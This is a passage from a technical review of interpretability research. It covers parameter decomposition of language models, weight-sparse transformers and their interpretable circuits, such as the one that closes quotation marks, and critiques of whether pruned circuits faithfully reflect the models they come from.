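The edit worked, but it also changed other predictions. To judge these side effects, the researchers trained low-rank additions to the same matrix, a standard method called LoRA, and penalized them for changing the 20 tokens on either side of the emoticon. With only 10 training examples, LoRA had the better trade-off between success and side effects on those tokens, but not on text in general. With 947 examples, it had the better trade-off on both the nearby tokens and general text.

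The hand edit is therefore not the best way to change this behaviour when examples are plentiful. Its advantage is that someone can write it in one line and explain why it should work, without collecting examples for the edit itself. The researchers say they cherry-picked the task because the model had subcomponents devoted to emoticons. Their edit was the first one they tried, and it ignores the layer between the edited matrix and the output, so a more careful version might have fewer side effects.

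### Prospects for larger models

Bushnaq and colleagues think parameter decomposition is now more or less ready to use on larger models that people care about. In the paper itself, they are more cautious and expect to run into unforeseen problems with larger models.

The decomposition requires a lot of compute. The helper network that predicts importance is a transformer with eight layers and a width of 2,048. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It trained on a quarter as many tokens as that model, so by the usual estimate (compute grows with parameters times tokens) training the helper alone took about twice as much compute as training the original model. The adversarial search adds to this. If the ratio stayed the same, decomposing a large commercial model would take more compute than training it. Bushnaq and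 colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for a chosen kind of text, which would take less compute but would not cover anything else.

Mechanisms in constant use are also hard to separate. If a matrix contains two mechanisms that are both needed at every token, their pieces always have full importance, and a different split of the same sum could score just as well. The identity matrix in the SPD tests had this problem. VPD can find a mechanism that is nearly always on, as the previous-token pair shows, but separating several in one layer would be harder. General skills that a large model uses on most text may be hard to separate for the same reason.

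Early outside work has been small in scale. *SVD and VPD* describes a run on ten MLP matrices from a different, fine-tuned model, with 128 subcomponents per matrix. The run ended after 11,800 of a planned 50,000 steps. VPD normally starts with many subcomponents in use and reduces the number throughout training, so a run that ends this early gives little indication of how many the finished decomposition would need. *components browser* displays automatically labelled rank-one components from one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a model for writing code, and compares which ones are in use before and after fine-tuning. Both apply this kind of decomposition to new models without repeating the main tests on the original one.

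The most basic uncertainty is how to recognize a correct decomposition, and a larger model would not resolve it. Shi and colleagues point out that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers mostly have to evaluate their estimates indirectly. When VPD fails after 160 steps of adversarial search, the cause could be a bad decomposition or interference that even a correct one would contain. To learn how many steps a correct decomposition should survive, researchers would need a network with known circuits and a known amount of interference. The toy network that seemed to compute in superposition might have served this purpose, but its low loss turned out to depend on an unintended mixing of its inputs.

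## Transformers trained with most weights at zero

Decomposition methods search a trained network for units that are easier to interpret than its individual weights. The alternative is to train a network whose weights are interpretable from the start. Bilinear layers are a partial step, because they change the architecture but leave the weights dense. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, called channels, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

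### Training on a budget of weights

The models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions. They are trained on Python code generated by larger OpenAI models. At each training step, the optimizer updates every weight, including those that are currently zero. The procedure then keeps the largest entries in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights, of which two may be nonzero, and an update turns (0.900, 0.012, 0, 0) into (0.901, 0.010, 0.011, −0.002). The third weight is now larger than the second and replaces it, so the network's connections can change throughout training.

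Training works better if the network starts dense, so Gao and colleagues lower the number of nonzero weights gradually over the first half of training. They also keep only the largest quarter of the activations in most places in the network. They leave one part dense, a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone. Without it, the network would have to use some of its few nonzero weights to memorize common pairs of tokens.

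### Cutting out a circuit

To measure how readable a model is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a line of Python can continue in one of two ways. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes and edges in the model that could still do it. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

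Every node gets a switch $s_i$, which is either 1 or 0. A node that is switched off keeps its average activation $\bar{x}_i$ from the training text, whatever the input:

$$x_i \;\to\; s_i\,x_i + (1-s_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad \text{minimize } L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i s_i$$

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the switches. A switch has no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The measure of interpretability is the average number of edges left in the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 on each task. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 86% would have this loss.

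### The circuit that closes a string

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. After `print("hello`, for example, the next token should be `")` and not `')`. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The first MLP layer reads the opening token and writes to two residual channels. Channel 985 is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of mark. Channel 460 records the type, with a positive value for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote. In a later layer, one attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The last token always sends the same positive query, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Here is the calculation for a prompt of 20 tokens, with invented weights:

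| Quantity | String opened with `("` | String opened with `('` |
|---|---|---|
| Quote detector at the opening token | 2 | 2 |
| Quote type at the opening token | 1 | −1 |
| Key (2 × detector) | 4 | 4 |
| Attention score (query of 2 × key) | 8 | 8 |
| Share of attention on the opening token | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Value (1.5 × type) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Score for `")` minus score for `')` | 5.96 | −5.96 |

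The last row assumes that the head's output raises one token's score and lowers the other's, with weights of 2 and −2. The right token then gets a probability of 99.7%. A person can state each weight's role and predict the effect of changing it. If the weight from the type channel to the value changed sign, the model would choose the wrong mark every time.

Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account on the full model. Replacing the query with a constant throughout the training text raised the loss by 0.000026, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147. The query therefore acts almost, but not entirely, like a constant. Ablating the small circuits and leaving the rest of the model intact also badly damaged performance on the tasks.

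The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges in total, and the task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit by following the edges, without knowing the task. But some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The researchers chose the circuits they examined by hand because those circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

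### Predicting a mistake

A second circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. One attention head attends evenly over the text, so it outputs the average of an "opening bracket" signal. Another head applies a threshold to this average to detect a nested list.

An average depends on both the number of brackets and the length of the list. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, and one gives 0.05. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat list. Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model makes this mistake on long lists. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list.

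These successful predictions are the best evidence for any of the circuits, because they concern the whole model and inputs not used in the pruning. But Gao and colleagues needed the task to find this circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and the parts left out of their description add another 1,217.

### Size, capability and cost

For the main comparison, Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on ordinary code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Counting edges favours the sparse model almost by definition, since 20 channels and 20 neurons in a dense circuit have 400 weights between them, however simple the computation is. The count is still fair because a reader would have to account for all 400, but a smaller circuit need not contain fewer concepts.

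With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes it more capable and its circuits smaller, because there are more possible places for its connections. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* interprets the effect of width as a sign that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. The accompanying paper is more cautious and reports difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues cite the same work in their survey and still list this difficulty as a challenge.

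Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability, partly because of hardware. Graphics processors have circuits designed to multiply matrices in solid blocks, but these can't be used when the nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but think it can never close, so they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

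### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse models are unlikely to be deployed, so their value depends on what researchers can learn from them about dense models. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with an encoder and a decoder, together called a bridge, before each attention and MLP layer. The encoder converts the dense model's activations into activations for the sparse model, and the decoder does the reverse. The sparse model is trained both to predict code and to work in hybrids of the two models. For example, if the dense model runs the first three layers and the sparse model runs the rest, the hybrid's predictions should match the dense model's.

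They tested bridges between a dense and a sparse model with four layers each. The sparse model had a channel for the type of quotation mark, like the one in the circuit above. They gave both models a double-quoted string, set this channel to its single-quote value, and used the bridge to translate the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that distinguishes `while True`, which needs a colon, from `return True`, which does not. The dense model became more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

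Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The tests on two hand-picked channels show that the bridge can find directions in the dense model that carry the right information. Sparse autoencoders can do that too, and a bridge is essentially one whose features are the sparse model's channels. Neither test shows that the dense model's weights compute the quote type the same way the sparse model's weights do, because the sparse model, like a transcoder, learned to imitate the dense one. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

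### Circuits that differ from the model

Pruning searches for any set of nodes that does the task, and the model may do the task in another way. Drori tested for this in February 2026 in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, using two-layer transformers trained on simple English stories:

| Width of residual stream | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
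| 128 | all | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

The tasks were to match a pronoun to a name ("when leo ran to the beach, he"), to match it to the first of two names ("when leo went to the shop, mia urged him"), and to tell questions from statements. Drori mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits on both pronoun tasks. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the advantage does not come only from counting edges. On the question task, one of the three sparse models had no advantage.

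The circuits looked interpretable, but they failed several checks against the models they came from. In the first check, Drori replaced the correct pronouns with nonsense targets, so the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The nonsense task was harder than the real one, which needed about 10 nodes, but pruning should not have found any such circuit if it only uncovers what the model does.

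Another pruned circuit leaves out the step in which an attention head in the full model attends from the last token to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so its head attends equally to every token, and it works only because the remaining value nodes respond to little besides names. Some nodes also respond to different inputs after pruning. For example, one node is positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit.

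The last check used new inputs. In the training prompts for the two-name task, the names always had opposite genders, so a model could succeed by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right on 89% of such prompts and on 81% of prompts whose names had the same gender, so it must mostly use the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, because they used the opposite of the second name's gender.

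Normalization explains some of this, because the model rescales the residual stream before its last step. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, and the whole vector has length 20. The answer's share is $5/20 = 0.25$. If pruning keeps five of these nodes and the length falls to 2, the share is still $0.5/2 = 0.25$, so a tenth of the nodes appears to be enough. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger. Fixing the scale made circuits from the 3,072-dimensional model generalize better but those from the 1,024-dimensional model generalize worse, so normalization cannot be the only problem.

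Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero rather than to their averages, because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. One commenter on the post reported generally finding that averages give smaller circuits. A developer of parameter decomposition replied that the same problem occurs in that method and recommended adversarial ablation, as in VPD. Another commenter doubted one of Drori's supporting arguments, that masks can find working circuits even in random networks, and wrote that finding a usable screw in a heap of random metal does not make real screws uninformative.

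Drori's results concern the pruning method and do not settle whether sparse training is worthwhile. They weaken the 16-fold figure more than the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes in the unpruned model. Gao and colleagues rely on pruning and average-value ablation for the average over 20 tasks, and they acknowledge that their circuits would not pass stricter tests in which removed nodes take varied values instead of their average. Drori proposes repeating the comparison with dense models once a pruning method passes a test of faithfulness.

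### Sparse weights in larger models

Yan, Huang and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model the size of GPT-2 Small on web text, with 26.8 million nonzero weights in its attention and MLP layers (*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, 2026). On two of their four tasks, removing the circuit they had found made little difference to performance or slightly improved it, so the model did not rely on that circuit.

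This is weak evidence that sparse training fails at larger sizes. Yan and colleagues set only about 68% of the weights to zero, compared with up to 99.9% for Gao and colleagues, and switched off the limit on activations. They also ranked nodes with gradients instead of learning the switches, although Gao and colleagues had found that learned pruning gives far smaller circuits than such rankings.

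Yan and colleagues were mainly testing a cheaper alternative, which makes an existing dense model sparse after training. They approximate each weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a rank-one piece that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. After they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of the model trained to be sparse, and took less than 1% as much training text. Removing the circuits they extracted from this version did hurt performance on all four tasks. They also replaced single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

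But a piece with few connections is not necessarily readable. In a dense model, a residual coordinate has no meaning of its own, so we learn little about what a piece does from knowing that it writes to five of them. Training a model to be sparse creates some pressure for its coordinates to have meanings, and a dense model factorized after training was never under that pressure. Yan and colleagues labelled six of the pieces most important for comparing numbers, and four seemed to concern numbers or quantities.

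### Superposition on a budget

Some kinds of superposition need more nonzero weights than giving each feature its own dimension. The pentagon network stores five features, and nine of its ten weights are nonzero. Separate dimensions would need only five nonzero weights. Limiting the number of nonzero weights should therefore favor separate dimensions when the network has plenty of width.

However, a feature that uses one channel takes one weight no matter how many other features share that channel. Two features can share a channel as opposites, for example, and still take one weight each. The quote-type channel arguably works like this, though one could equally call it a single feature with two values. So the limit on nonzero weights pushes features onto the axes, but it does not by itself stop several features from sharing an axis. Whether they share one depends on how much the sharing harms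 predictions and on how many channels there are.

*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post by one of the method's developers, claims that weight sparsity guarantees sparse connections with no interference weights. This is true if each neuron and channel represents one feature. If two features share a channel, every weight that reads from the channel applies to both features, and one of the two resulting virtual weights may be interference.

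Gao and colleagues report that in their more complex circuits, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, although much less than in dense models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could robustly explain only 15% of the nonzero weights in one of these models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, or that their models are too narrow, with only thousands of channels, compared with millions of features in sparse dictionaries. The benefit of extra width fits the second explanation, but nobody has trained a sparse model wide enough to test it.

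### What carries over to dense models

The losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens are about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models trained from different seeds, but models could have high losses on the same tokens while using different internal mechanisms. The mistake on long lists is more specific evidence of a shared mechanism, because Gao and colleagues predicted it from the sparse circuit and dense models of similar capability make it too. But any model that counts brackets by averaging over the text would make this mistake, whether its weights are sparse or dense.

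*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares circuits more directly, by further training dense models to make their attention sparse. In GPT-2, the circuits before and after this training overlap by about 40 to 50%, so much of the computation changes even when the sparse model starts as the dense one. There is no obvious reason to expect a closer match from a sparse model trained from scratch.

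*Sparse Transformer* gives the most detailed picture of how sparse and dense models might be related. Its model has dense weights, but only eight neurons per layer can be active at once. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the model's layers, which has 8,192. Each sparse neuron's role was spread mostly across about 20 dense neurons, and most of each dense neuron's activity came from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four unrelated functions, including predicting parts of the body after "own" and expressions of time after "upon". A dense neuron's weights were also partly predictable from those of the sparse neurons it combined. Their cosine similarity with a weighted average of the sparse neurons' weights was about 0.60 on average, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

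Superposition predicts this result, and here the researchers knew the original units. However, the dense layer had to reproduce another layer's behaviour with an eighth as many neurons, so some mixing was unavoidable. A dense model trained directly on the same stories might learn different features, and researchers could not look up which 150 features its neurons combine.
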